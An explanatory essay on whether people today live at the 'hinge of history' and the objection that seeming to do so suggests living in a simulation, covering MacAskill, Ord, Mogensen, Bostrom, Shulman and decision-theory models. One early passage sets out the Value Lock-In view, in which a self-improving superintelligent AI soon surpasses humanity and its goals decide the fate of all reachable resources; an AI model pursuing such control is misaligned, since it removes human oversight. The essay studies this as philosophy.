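# The simulation objection to living at the hinge of history

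## What is the hinge of history claim, and what is the simulation objection to it?

The hinge of history claim is that people alive today live at the most influential time there will ever be, or are among the most influential people who will ever live. It matters mainly to longtermists, who think actions should be judged mostly, or in large part, by their effects on the very long-run future. Many longtermists work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Those who think the present is decisive usually give advanced AI as the reason. The simulation objection is that people who seem to live at such an important time have some reason to suspect that they live in a simulation, because later civilisations with enough computing power might simulate such a time far more often than an ordinary one. Work on existential risk would probably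 achieve less in a simulation.

### Parfit's claim and two ways to support it

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote "We live during the hinge of history" in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before and would give people even greater powers. He argued that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would outlive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he added that if no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe, only humans can found a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and the present may be the critical period in the history of the universe as well as of humanity.

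William MacAskill, in the chapter *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022), found that Parfit simply asserts all of this in his written work. MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the resources its members have. He describes two worldviews that could support Parfit's position.

One is the Time of Perils view, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself, with nuclear weapons and soon with engineered pathogens, before gaining the wisdom to control that power. Within a few centuries, people will either gain that wisdom or settle other planets, and the danger will fall. This supports Parfit's claim only if the danger is temporary and people can do something about it. If extinction risk stayed high permanently, humanity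 could not expect a long future, so reducing the risk today would save far less.

The other is the Value Lock-In view, which holds that a coming technology will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill links it above all to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think the technology will be AI that exceeds human intelligence. On their account, an AI that can improve itself gets better at doing so, and perhaps within days or weeks it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. From then on, its goals, or those of whoever controls it, determine what happens to all the resources within reach. If that happens soon, little that anyone does afterwards could matter as much.

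### Influentialness

MacAskill replaces the vague words "important" and "critical" with a measure he calls influentialness, which is the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time instead of investing it. Investing includes recruiting future altruists as well as saving money. Influentialness depends on knowledge as much as on opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, had little influentialness despite living at a pivotal moment.

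MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether to spend money now or invest it and give later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than the world economy's growth rate, the fund's share of that economy also grows sevenfold over the same period. A delay of two centuries matters very little to someone who thinks civilisation may last billions of years. Longtermists therefore have a reason to wait, and the hinge claim is the obvious objection to waiting, because a larger fund later may not make up for opportunities that exist only now.

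### The base-rate and inductive arguments

MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is probably false. His base-rate argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers in the actual world. For example, a Scot with no evidence about how funny they are should put their chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. The same rule applies to influence. Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come, which is a low figure if humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy. Your prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then one in a hundred million.

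Raising that prior to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for either worldview consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened yet, and MacAskill sees no reason to give them much more weight than the trial.

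MacAskill finds the hinge claim "fishy" because it is improbable and has a rival explanation, namely bad reasoning. Improbability alone would not be enough. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is astronomically improbable, yet nobody who deals one doubts what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the dealer will suspect that nobody shuffled them. Bad reasoning could explain the hinge claim because people see the importance of their own time more easily than that of any other. MacAskill cites Li Si, a thinker of the Qin dynasty in ancient China, who told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

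MacAskill's inductive argument does not depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, had never heard of most existential risks and held moral views that few people would now defend. A longtermist today would prefer that such a person had passed their money on instead of using it to try to improve the far future. He thinks the same of people in 1920 and 1970, though he admits the case is less clear. Influentialness has grown with knowledge, and knowledge should keep growing, so the people who inherit today's resources will probably use them better than we would.

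### Replies from Ord and Mogensen

MacAskill (2019) posted a first version of the base-rate argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and a required Bayes factor of 10,000. The main challenge came early, in the comments, from Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Ord replied that MacAskill was wrong to spread the prior probability evenly over a long stretch of the future. He argued that the probability should fall over time, because extinction or a lock-in of values can happen only once, and an early one rules out a later one.

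Ord's alternative starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a pivotal event about a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring in this one. Ord prefers to count lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting by lives puts the chance of a pivotal event in the coming century at about 5%, or 2.5% on the variant of the rule that he favours. Fairly ordinary evidence could raise either figure above 10%.

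MacAskill answered that the rule gives wrong answers for other superlatives. Under it, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where the future population is radically unknown or where one occurrence prevents any others. He also conceded that, on the simplest version of his prior, the chance that no pivotal event would have happened by now is only 1 in 2,001.

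Ord and MacAskill are partly assigning probabilities to different things. Ord's figure is the chance of a decisive event in the coming century, while MacAskill's is the chance that we are the people who can do most about the future. A lock-in that nobody could steer would count towards Ord's figure but not MacAskill's. Ord is right, though, that a century in which humanity ended would have a decent chance of being the most influential. His reply also shows how much the answer depends on the choice of prior. Someone who gives Ord's prior a tenth of their confidence starts at 0.25% or more, which is at least 250,000 times higher than one in a hundred million.

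In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), a reply later published in *Analysis*, Andreas Mogensen objects to how MacAskill formulates the hinge claim. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will in fact live. Anyone who knew that would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen therefore requires only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which changes the prior. If *N* is the future population in millions, the prior of being among the million most influential people is E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, rather than 1/E(*N*). Small populations can dominate that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the one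 in a million trillion that MacAskill derived for a population spread across the galaxy.

This repair is limited, because a probability of one in 77,000 is still small and comes entirely from the possibility that the future is short. Great influence over a long future, which is what longtermists hope to have, remains improbable under the self-sampling assumption. Mogensen's criticism of the inductive argument is stronger. He cannot find a clear distinction between spending and investing in MacAskill's work, and he points out that if the returns to both had risen together, the historical trend would give no reason to save.

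### The simulation argument and the simulation objection

Mogensen does not discuss simulation. The simulation objection builds on an argument about ancestor simulations that Bostrom published in 2003. These are computer simulations of earlier people, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious and do not know they are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it can run such simulations, civilisations able to run them are extremely unlikely to run a significant number, or people now alive are almost certainly living in one. If advanced civilisations arise and run many ancestor simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours far outnumber unsimulated ones, and nobody can tell from the inside which they are. The argument does not settle which of the three claims holds. In *The Simulation Argument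 FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives a "substantial probability" to living in a simulation but prefers not to name a number.

Bostrom's argument applies to everybody, in dull centuries and eventful ones alike. The simulation objection is about people to whom their own time seems special. MacAskill set it out in the 2019 forum post, under the heading "The simulation update argument against HoH" (his abbreviation for the hinge of history hypothesis). Lightly reworded, it runs:

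1. If it seems to you that you live at the most influential time ever, you are much more likely to be in a simulation.
2. The case for focusing on AI safety and existential risk is much weaker if you are in a simulation than if you are not.
3. So you should not greatly raise your confidence in the proposition that matters most for action, which is that you are at the hinge of history *and* not in a simulation.

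MacAskill's main reason for the first premise is that our descendants would probably study the most influential period far more than others. His main reason for the premise about existential risk is that a simulated world probably has a short future.

He states the opening premise in two forms of different strength. In words, he says that seeming to live at the hinge makes a simulation "differentially much more likely", which is naturally read as a claim about a likelihood ratio. In symbols, he writes that, given this appearance, a simulation is far more probable than no simulation. That is a claim about the final odds, so it also depends on how probable a simulation was before considering the evidence. Someone who began by thinking ancestor simulations almost impossible could agree that the evidence favours a simulation and still believe they are not in one.

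The simulation argument does not show that the hinge claim is false. A person can accept the argument and still believe that the early twenty-first century was the most influential period in the unsimulated world, where the computers run and the long-run future takes shape. They would conclude only that they are probably living in a simulated copy of that period.

MacAskill calls the objection a special case of the base-rate argument. If you seem to be living at the most influential time ever, "something funny" is probably going on, and one possibility is that you are in a simulation. A commenter on the post reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a vast future lies ahead, people alive now seem to be astonishingly early in history, and one explanation is that they are in a simulation and not early.

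The simulation objection is related to the base-rate argument, but an answer to the base-rate argument need not answer the simulation objection. Ord's prior makes a hinge in this century unsurprising, which removes much of the reason to suspect that something odd is going on. But it doesn't affect how many simulations anyone runs. If later civilisations ran a thousand full simulations of this century, nearly everyone with the evidence people now have would be in a simulation, whether the prior for a hinge was 5% or one in a hundred million.

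### What MacAskill made of it

MacAskill put little weight on the objection. He claimed no credit for it, noting in the 2019 post that different people had come up with it independently quite a number of times. He was reluctant to move far towards believing that we live in a simulation, and preferred "more banal hypotheses", such as that some of the arguments for the hinge claim are not very strong. His credence in the hinge claim was then between 0.1% and 1%, an interval he described as made-up and unstable. He guessed that many longtermists he knew would have said more than 30%.

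The source to cite for MacAskill's version of the simulation objection is his forum post, since the objection does not appear in his academic work. In his September 2020 working paper, he presents two arguments against the hinge claim, the base-rate argument and the inductive argument, and never mentions simulation. He does not mention it in the 2022 chapter either, and he does not explain the omission in either text.

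MacAskill has since moved a good way towards the hinge claim. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he said that reasoning from the mechanics of a situation had predicted events better than his appeal to long-run trends, citing the coronavirus, solar power and AI as examples. He said the next five or ten years "really are a special time" because AI can go from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one only once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

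This change of mind weakens his earlier reason for setting the simulation objection aside. In 2019 he could attribute the apparent importance of the present to bad arguments. The stronger those arguments become, the less plausible that explanation is, and the more likely it is that we live either at a real hinge or in a simulation of one.

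## Why would people at a pivotal time be simulated more often, and how strong is that evidence?

The simulation objection works only if simulators prefer some parts of history to others. If every simulation reproduced the whole of human history, the same share of people would live through the hinge inside simulations as outside them, so seeming to live at the hinge would not be evidence for or against being simulated. The first premise therefore rests on the guess that later civilisations run many partial simulations and choose pivotal times for them.

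### Reasons to simulate a pivotal time

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, used what people simulate today to try to infer what later people would simulate. Some simulations would serve scholars who want to know what happened, or how history would have gone under other conditions. He thought that perhaps the vast majority would be entertainment. His example is a customer who wants to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium.

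Hanson expected simulators to save computing power by simulating fewer people in detail, just as an engineer simulating a vibrating aircraft wing uses finer detail where the wing bends most. The simulation of the party might cover only one building for one night. If the customer walked out into the city, the program might erase the guests and fill the street with people. Anyone far from the action, like a film extra in a crowd scene, might be generated from stored records of earlier runs or by a very simple program. People simulated in detail would therefore cluster around whatever interested the customer.

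Hanson advised that if our descendants prefer to simulate pivotal people and events, anyone who might be in a simulation should raise their estimate of the chance that the people and events around them are pivotal, and should expect to take part in those events. The simulation objection is the reverse inference, from seeming to live at a pivotal time to probably living in a simulation. Both inferences depend on how much more common pivotal lives are inside simulations than outside them. Hanson did not estimate this difference in his 2001 paper, nor did he argue that our descendants would have that preference.

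MacAskill gives a reason to expect more simulations of pivotal times in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Academics study the Industrial Revolution vastly more than fourth-century Indonesia, and he expects our descendants to take a similar interest in the most influential period. This is a fair reason to expect some preference, but it gives little indication of how strong that preference would be. If Hanson is right that most simulations are entertainment, historians' tastes matter less than those of audiences, who like drama and high-status characters. People who play video games set in the past spend more time as kings than as peasants. Few game designers would choose a period because it was influential in MacAskill's sense.

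*Our Reality*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a strategic motive. Its simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a superintelligence that pursues a worthless goal. As it expands through space, it expects to meet rival superintelligences, and it wants to know what they will be like so that it can decide what resources to devote to weapons and what trades to offer. Evolved minds vary less than the superintelligences they might build, so it simulates many evolved species up to the point where each builds a superintelligence. It stops there because running a rival in full could be dangerous. Most conscious people in these simulations would live shortly before that point, as we seem to.

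This would explain why the hinge seems to involve AI and not some other upheaval. But the proposal depends on many assumptions, and the post lists several that could fail. A superintelligence might estimate what its rivals are like without simulating anybody, simulations that use little computing power might contain no conscious observers, and intelligent life might be so rare that no rival ever appears. One commenter added that engineers do not simulate a car molecule by molecule, so a rough model of humanity might be enough to predict what AI it would build. Another thought that the simulator might need to run little more than the brains of the people directly involved in creating the AI. *Our Reality* also finds support too easily, because it counts both the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its physics as evidence while acknowledging that the two conflict.

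### Prominent people and everyone else

In a later blog post called *I'm a Sim, or You're Not*, Hanson guessed that simulators would run pivotal, "interesting" people in full detail more than a million times as often as ordinary people. He concluded that an interesting person's chance of being in a simulation is more than a million times an ordinary person's. This makes sense if "chance" means odds. If it means probability, the ordinary person's chance must be below one in a million, because a probability can't exceed 1. If an ordinary person should put the odds of being in a simulation at 1 to 9, a factor of a million gives the interesting person odds of about 111,000 to 1.

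Bostrom discusses the same idea in his FAQ, in answer to a question about what Elon Musk should believe. Simulators might run a few key people in enough detail to make them conscious and use less computation for everyone else. Prominent people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience. A famous person who thought their position too improbable to be luck would have an extra reason to suspect a simulation, beyond the one everybody has. Bostrom calls the epistemology of such inferences "murky".

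Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026, when Max Raskin asked him in *Interview with Nick Bostrom* whether his own success had changed his beliefs. Felton (2026), in *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation*, reports that Bostrom said it should to some degree, and gave Donald Trump and Musk as more extreme cases. He did not think it "a huge effect" compared with the reasons that everyone has. This is compatible with Hanson's factor of a million, because someone who already gives a simulation a one in three chance can at most triple that probability, however much the odds change.

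The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does not see how being simulated more often could give someone any extra reason to think they are in a simulation. On the classic simulation argument, he thinks, Trump should give about the same probability to being in a simulation as a janitor in Des Moines does, even if simulators run far more copies of Trump. If they ran a thousand copies of the janitor and a billion of Trump, the janitor would have a 99.9% chance of being in a simulation and Trump would be almost certain to be in one. Both of their probabilities therefore depend almost entirely on whether the simulations exist.

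Philosophers disagree about whether being Trump is evidence that there are many simulated Trumps. Under the self-sampling assumption it is, because a random observer is far more likely to be Trump in a world full of simulated Trumps. Someone who takes their own identity as given, and asks only how many people share their evidence, would not count being Trump as evidence of this. The same disagreement applies to living in a pivotal century.

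Most people in a pivotal century are not pivotal themselves. If simulators favoured prominent people as heavily as Hanson guessed, an ordinary life would be evidence against living in a partial simulation, even in a period that seemed pivotal. A reader of Hanson's blog post replied that ordinary people would still have to worry about complete simulations. If there were two complete simulations of history besides the original, an unremarkable person would have a two in three chance of being in one. That is correct, but complete simulations include every century, so they give people who seem to live at the hinge no more reason for suspicion than anyone else. The simulation objection is strongest if simulators want to include a whole period, bystanders and all. Otherwise it applies mainly to the few people whose own decisions seem likely to shape AI.

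### Strong evidence and a high final probability

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how far MacAskill's two versions of the first premise, a high likelihood ratio and a high final probability of simulation, can come apart:

final odds of a simulation = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If seeming to live at the hinge is 1,000 times more probable inside a simulation than outside one, it is very strong evidence for a simulation. Even so, someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would end at only 1 to 1,000, while someone who started at 1 to 9 would end at 111 to 1, a probability of over 99%. In the comments on MacAskill's post, a software engineer called the prior probability of a simulation "extraordinarily low" on grounds of common sense and physics. With a prior like that, even a ratio of 1,000 would leave a simulation improbable.

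A high final probability doesn't require strong evidence either. If someone were already 99% sure of living in a simulation, for Bostrom's general reasons, MacAskill's inequality would hold for them even if seeming to live at the hinge were no evidence. The simulation objection depends on the likelihood ratio because it is meant to show that seeming to live at the hinge should itself change people's minds.

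As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 trillion people live in the unsimulated world over its whole history, and that 10 billion of them, or one in 10,000, live through the hinge. If half of all simulated people live through it, the proportion of people who do is 5,000 times higher in simulations than in the unsimulated world.

But people know only that they *seem* to live at the hinge. MacAskill suggested that someone who did not live there might still have a 1% chance of seeing strong-looking evidence of it. He thought this reasonable if just one century in the past 10,000 years had offered such evidence, an assumption he called conservative given early Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. With a 1% chance, the ratio falls from 5,000 to about 50, and it could not exceed 100 even if every simulated person saw such evidence. A ratio of that size is still substantial, but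 the result then depends heavily on the prior.

### A model with three hypotheses

Another commenter on the post built a small model that includes false alarms. It has three possible explanations of why we seem to live at the hinge, each with a prior probability:

- We really do live at the hinge: 0.001.
- We live in a simulation: 0.1.
- The arguments for the hinge claim are convincing but mistaken: 0.01.

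The commenter assumed that our time would certainly look like the hinge if any of these were true, and would not otherwise. The probability that it looks like the hinge is then roughly the sum of the priors, 0.111. Dividing each prior by that sum gives about 0.9% for a real hinge, 90% for a simulation and 9% for mistaken arguments. All three become about nine times more probable, so simulation is still the most probable because its prior was much higher than the others.

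The weakest assumption is that every simulation would look like a hinge. Simulators might prefer medieval courts, or quiet towns, or worlds quite unlike any in their own past. If only some simulated people see a hinge, the 0.1 has to be multiplied by their share, and the results change a great deal:

| Share of simulated people who see a hinge | Real hinge | Simulation | Mistaken arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
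| All | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 8% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 90% |

At one in a hundred, a simulation is no more probable than a real hinge, and at one in a thousand, MacAskill's "more banal" explanation, that the arguments are mistaken, is easily the most probable. One in a thousand would still be ten times the share of people who live through the hinge in the example of 100 trillion people, so simulators could markedly prefer pivotal times and mistaken arguments would still be the most probable explanation under the model.

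The result also depends on the prior for a real hinge. Using the 5% that Toby Ord proposed for a pivotal event this century, and keeping the other two priors the same, gives 31% for a real hinge, 63% for a simulation and 6% for mistaken arguments. But the other two probably can't both stay the same, because raising the prior for a real hinge this century also raises the prior for simulated copies of it. The model treats these two priors as separate numbers, although the ratio between them is partly a guess about how many copies simulators make.

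The argument also risks counting the same evidence twice. A different commenter pointed out that most of the force of the original simulation argument comes from the idea that early humans would be especially interesting to simulate. They would probably be interesting because they have so much influence over the universe yet take so little computing power to simulate, which is very close to MacAskill's reason for his first premise. Someone who gives a 10% chance to being in a simulation may have reached that figure through this reasoning. If the whole 10% rests on it, they have already taken the importance of the period into account and should stay near 10% rather than go up to 90%.

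### What progress in AI changes

The model's figure of 0.01 for convincing but mistaken arguments dates from 2019, and the progress of 2025 and 2026 is much harder to attribute to bad reasoning. If we lower the figure to 0.001 to reflect that progress, the probability that the arguments are mistaken falls from 9% to 1%. But the probability of a real hinge rises only from 0.9% to 1%, while the probability of a simulation rises from 90% to 98%. Even if a mistake were impossible, the chance of a real hinge would be only 1 in 101.

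As AI progress makes a mistake less likely, nearly all of the probability it loses goes to simulation, because simulation remains 100 times as likely as a real hinge. People in a faithful simulation of these years see the same progress as people in the original, so seeing it cannot help anyone tell which they are. But if only one simulated person in a thousand sees a hinge, a real hinge is ten times as likely as a simulation, and ruling out a mistake raises the chance of a real hinge from 9% to 91%. AI progress is strong evidence that the apparent importance of the present is not a mistake. Whether a real hinge is probable depends on what simulators like to simulate, and AI progress is almost no evidence about that.

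The ratio may change outside the model. Bostrom notes that if humanity came close to technological maturity with no clear peril in sight, it would seem less likely that civilisations generally go extinct before reaching that stage, and more likely that we are in a simulation. Continued AI progress without a catastrophe would therefore be some evidence for a simulation. But Bostrom also suggests that simulators might end a simulated civilisation soon after it begins to use too much computing power. If they do, each further year in which the world builds more computers without being shut down is modest evidence against a simulation.

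*Our Reality* treats the speed of recent progress as a clue that we are simulated, because a simulator might rush its subjects towards the critical phase to save money. But nobody knows how fast AI develops in an unsimulated world, so we have nothing to compare that speed with.

### Can people in a simulation know what simulators want?

If we live in a simulation, the historians who neglect fourth-century Indonesia live in it too, and we may learn nothing from their habits about whoever runs it. So as someone becomes more convinced that they are in a simulation, they have less reason to trust the evidence that convinced them.

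Bostrom replies that at least one of his three alternatives is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the world outside it permits simulations and contains at least one, so one of the alternatives is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the usual reasoning holds.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on which times simulators prefer to simulate, because he concludes only that at least one of his three propositions is true. The simulation objection does depend on this. Our being in a simulation would imply that somebody ran one, but not that simulators run pivotal times more often than others.

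Carlsmith distinguishes two forms of the simulation argument. In the first, we start from an ordinary picture of the world, add the many simulations that our descendants will run, and conclude that we can't tell which of the people in the picture we are. He thinks this form fails, because we usually can tell. If a future government permitted only simulations of squid-people with tentacle arms, anyone who believed this and saw human arms could conclude that they were not one of those simulated people. Ancestor simulations differ from this case only in degree. Our descendants' records will be patchy, so no simulated person will have exactly the books on Carlsmith's shelf. If he believes the whole picture, he can tell which person in it he is by looking at his books.

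He does not think the books really prove anything. Suppose a scientist is about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with experiences just like the scientist's own. The scientist would naturally worry about being one of the nine. If the copying were slightly imperfect, so that the random specks of light in their visual fields differed, it would be silly for the scientist to stop worrying for that reason.

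Carlsmith's second form, which he credits mainly to Katja Grace, is meant to explain why. Someone may believe that unsimulated people with exactly their observations will create huge numbers of simulated people with different observations. But in other possible worlds with the same structure, another civilisation did the creating, and the person with these observations is one of the simulated people. Nothing makes such worlds much less probable before any observation, and they fit the observations equally well, so they deserve serious weight.

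The comparison is between whole worlds, so it does not require a simulated person's evidence about their descendants to be accurate. The simulation objection can therefore avoid the problem of the historians. A person who expects humanity's descendants to simulate mostly pivotal times should also take seriously the worlds in which some other civilisation did so and the early twenty-first century is one of its simulations.

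Carlsmith is wary of the second form too. He is unsure how to decide which worlds count as similar in structure, and he worries that it invites an epistemic version of Pascal's mugging, in which far-fetched hypotheses gain influence because they involve enormous numbers. The second form also makes the hinge claim harder to assess, because the share of simulated people who see a hinge then depends on which kinds of simulator are more probable before anyone has looked at the world. Evidence about what historians choose to study can do little to settle that share, yet changing it in the three-hypothesis model moved the probability of a simulation from 90% to below 1%.

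## Does a high chance of being simulated cancel the value of acting at a hinge?

A person can be nearly certain of living in a simulation and still have most of their expected influence in the unsimulated world. If they are not simulated, their work on existential risk might affect everyone who will ever live, and a small chance of that can outweigh a large chance of affecting almost nobody. One commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* estimated that, for a pure utilitarian, a 90% chance of being in a simulation cuts the value of reducing existential risk about tenfold. The commenter thought the case for that work was many orders of magnitude stronger than it needed to be, so a tenfold cut would hardly matter.

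### Shulman's numbers

Carl Shulman, who advises longtermist donors on existential risk, gave a fuller reply in the same comments. Suppose that people at the hinge can influence 10⁶⁰ future people and later civilisations simulate their lives 10⁵⁰ times, while people at a less important time can influence 10⁵⁵ and have their lives simulated 10⁴² times. Simulated people can affect nothing beyond their own lives.

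Simulators in this example run hinge lives 100 million times as often as lives at the other time, but that doesn't reduce what the originals achieve. If we add up the effects of everyone who reasons alike, both originals and copies, the total is about 10⁶⁰ at the hinge and about 10⁵⁵ at the other time, so the hinge is 100,000 times as important.

The order reverses if we ask what a person who doesn't know whether they are the original can expect to achieve. At the hinge, the average is 10⁶⁰ / 10⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰ future people per copy. At the other time, it is 10⁵⁵ / 10⁴² = 10¹³, or 1,000 times as many. Even the lower average is ten billion people, far more than the single life a simulated person can affect, so on either count people at the hinge should act mainly for the case in which they are originals. The two counts give different answers about how much the hinge matters compared with other times.

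Shulman made one exception, writing that things might be different if simulations were so numerous that most of the value in history lay inside them. His own figures may be close to that point. Simulated lives are a tiny minority under those figures only if 10⁵⁰ is the total number of simulated lives. If simulators instead run each of the 8 billion people at the hinge 10⁵⁰ times, there are 8 × 10⁵⁹ simulated lives, nearly as many as there are future people, and the average per copy falls from ten billion people to just over one. Helping the people nearby might then do as much good as protecting the long-run future. Brian Tomasik works through this comparison in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. Shulman chose his figures for illustration, and nobody has good evidence about the real ones.

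### MacAskill's answer

MacAskill agreed with part of this. He accepted that someone who thinks a real hinge very improbable might still do best to act as if they were at one, because if they aren't, they are probably in a simulation, where little they do matters. The three-hypothesis model supports this. It makes mistaken arguments about ten times as probable as a real hinge, however many simulated people see a hinge. If acts inside a simulation have negligible effects, the probability of being in one makes no difference to the choice between acting on the hinge claim and ignoring it.

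He thought the simulation argument could still change what people should do, by making the most influential time less important relative to the next most influential ones. He found it "somewhat plausible" that a person at the most influential time is 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation as a person at the twentieth most influential, although the top time is not 1,000 times as influential. If so, people should give more relative weight than before to the possibility that they live at the twentieth. This favours patience, since a longtermist at that time has reason to save for any more influential times ahead. The argument does not justify giving up on the long-run future, because both possibilities matter only through what someone who is not simulated could do for that future.

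The mathematician Olle Häggström spotted a slip in MacAskill's argument. Expected impact depends on the chance of *not* being in a simulation, so MacAskill needs that chance to be 1,000 times smaller at the top time, which is different from the chance of a simulation being 1,000 times larger. If the chance of a simulation rises 1,000-fold, from 0.05% to 50%, the chance of not being in one only roughly halves. But a small rise from 99% to 99.999% cuts the chance of not being in one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

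With this correction, MacAskill's answer amounts to taking the average per copy. In Shulman's example, a person at the hinge is 100 million times less likely to be an original but has 100,000 times the influence if they are, giving the same 1,000-fold disadvantage.

### Two rules for belief and two for choice

Johannes Treutlein, who works on decision theory, objected that MacAskill was combining the self-sampling assumption with causal decision theory, a questionable pairing. Under causal decision theory, you should count only what your own act causes, while under evidential decision theory you should also count what your act indicates, including what your copies will do.

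Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always find the million.

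Treutlein's example also needs an alternative to self-sampling, the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Self-sampling doesn't favour a hypothesis merely because it contains more observers.

The example has two possible worlds, equally likely at the outset, with one real person in each. In the hinge world, simulators also run 1,000 copies of that person. The copies cannot tell that they are copies, and their acts have no impact. The lesser world has no copies.

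Under self-sampling, each world keeps its probability of one half. If you are in the hinge world, you have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the real person, so your overall probability of being the real person there is 1 in 2,002. Your probability of being the real person in the lesser world is 1 in 2, which is 1,001 times higher.

Under self-indication, the hinge world is 1,001 times as probable as the lesser one because it has 1,001 times as many people. You are then equally likely to be any of the 1,002 possible people, so you are as likely to be the real person in one world as in the other. Self-indication therefore leaves the hinge as important as it was, even though it raises your probability of being simulated from about 50% to 99.8%.

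Evidential decision theory gives the same result without self-indication. All 1,001 people in the hinge world reason alike, so whichever of them you are, your choice indicates what the original does. The original's impact is then weighted by the full probability of the hinge world, one half.

To see what the choice of rules does to a decision, suppose that spending now does 100 units of good if the original does it in the hinge world, and that saving does 1 unit of good if the real person does it in the lesser world. Neither act does any good in the other world. The expected good is then:

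| Rules | Spending now | Saving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, causal | 0.05 | 0.5 | Saving, by 10 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, evidential | 50 | 0.5 | Spending, by 100 to 1 |
| Self-indication, causal | 0.1 | 0.001 | Spending, by 100 to 1 |
| Self-indication, evidential | 99.9 | 0.001 | Spending, by 100,000 to 1 |
| Best plan made for everyone in advance | 50 | 0.5 | Spending, by 100 to 1 |

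Treutlein objects that self-sampling with causal decision theory departs from the plan someone would make if they were coordinating everyone's actions beforehand. He offered the two pairs that match this plan as alternatives. Self-indication with evidential decision theory also favours spending, but it exaggerates the hinge's advantage about a thousandfold because it counts the copies twice, once in working out where you are and again in working out what your choice indicates.

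The example assumes that the two worlds are equally likely at the start. If the hinge world were 1,000 times less probable from the start, even the best advance plan would favour saving, by 10 to 1. Treutlein's point removes the extra discount for simulations but does not affect MacAskill's base-rate argument.

The figure of 1,001 to 1 also depends on there being nobody else in either world. If each world has a trillion other people, a random observer is about 1,001 times as likely to have your experiences in the hinge world as in the lesser one. That evidence for the hinge world cancels the discount almost exactly. Under self-sampling, a larger total population then makes you less likely to be the original. With Shulman's 10⁶⁰ people in the hinge world and 10⁵⁵ in the lesser one, you are 100,000 times less likely to be the original at the hinge than your counterpart in the lesser world,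 which exactly offsets the original's 100,000-fold greater influence. The number of simulations hardly affects this result as long as simulated people are a small minority. So MacAskill's answer needs a narrow view of who counts as an observer, as well as self-sampling and causal decision theory.

### The charge of a sure loss

Treutlein added that the pair he criticised is "probably" open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good when offered but together lose money whatever happens. He gave no example, but his two worlds provide one if the original and the copies share a bank account.

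Before anyone knows which world is real, their representative accepts a bet that pays $500 in the hinge world and costs $490 in the lesser one, which is a good bet at even odds. Later, a bookmaker offers every person, real or simulated, a bet that pays $2 in the lesser world and costs $1 in the hinge world. Under self-sampling the odds are still even, and under causal decision theory each person considers only their own bet, so everyone accepts. In the lesser world, the account loses $490 and gains $2 from one person's bet. In the hinge world, it gains $500 and loses $1 on each of 1,001 people's bets. The account therefore loses about $500 in either world.

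A causal decision theorist who used self-indication would refuse the later bet, because they would be almost sure they were in the hinge world. An evidential decision theorist who used self-sampling would refuse it too, because accepting would be evidence that 1,001 people were about to lose a dollar each.

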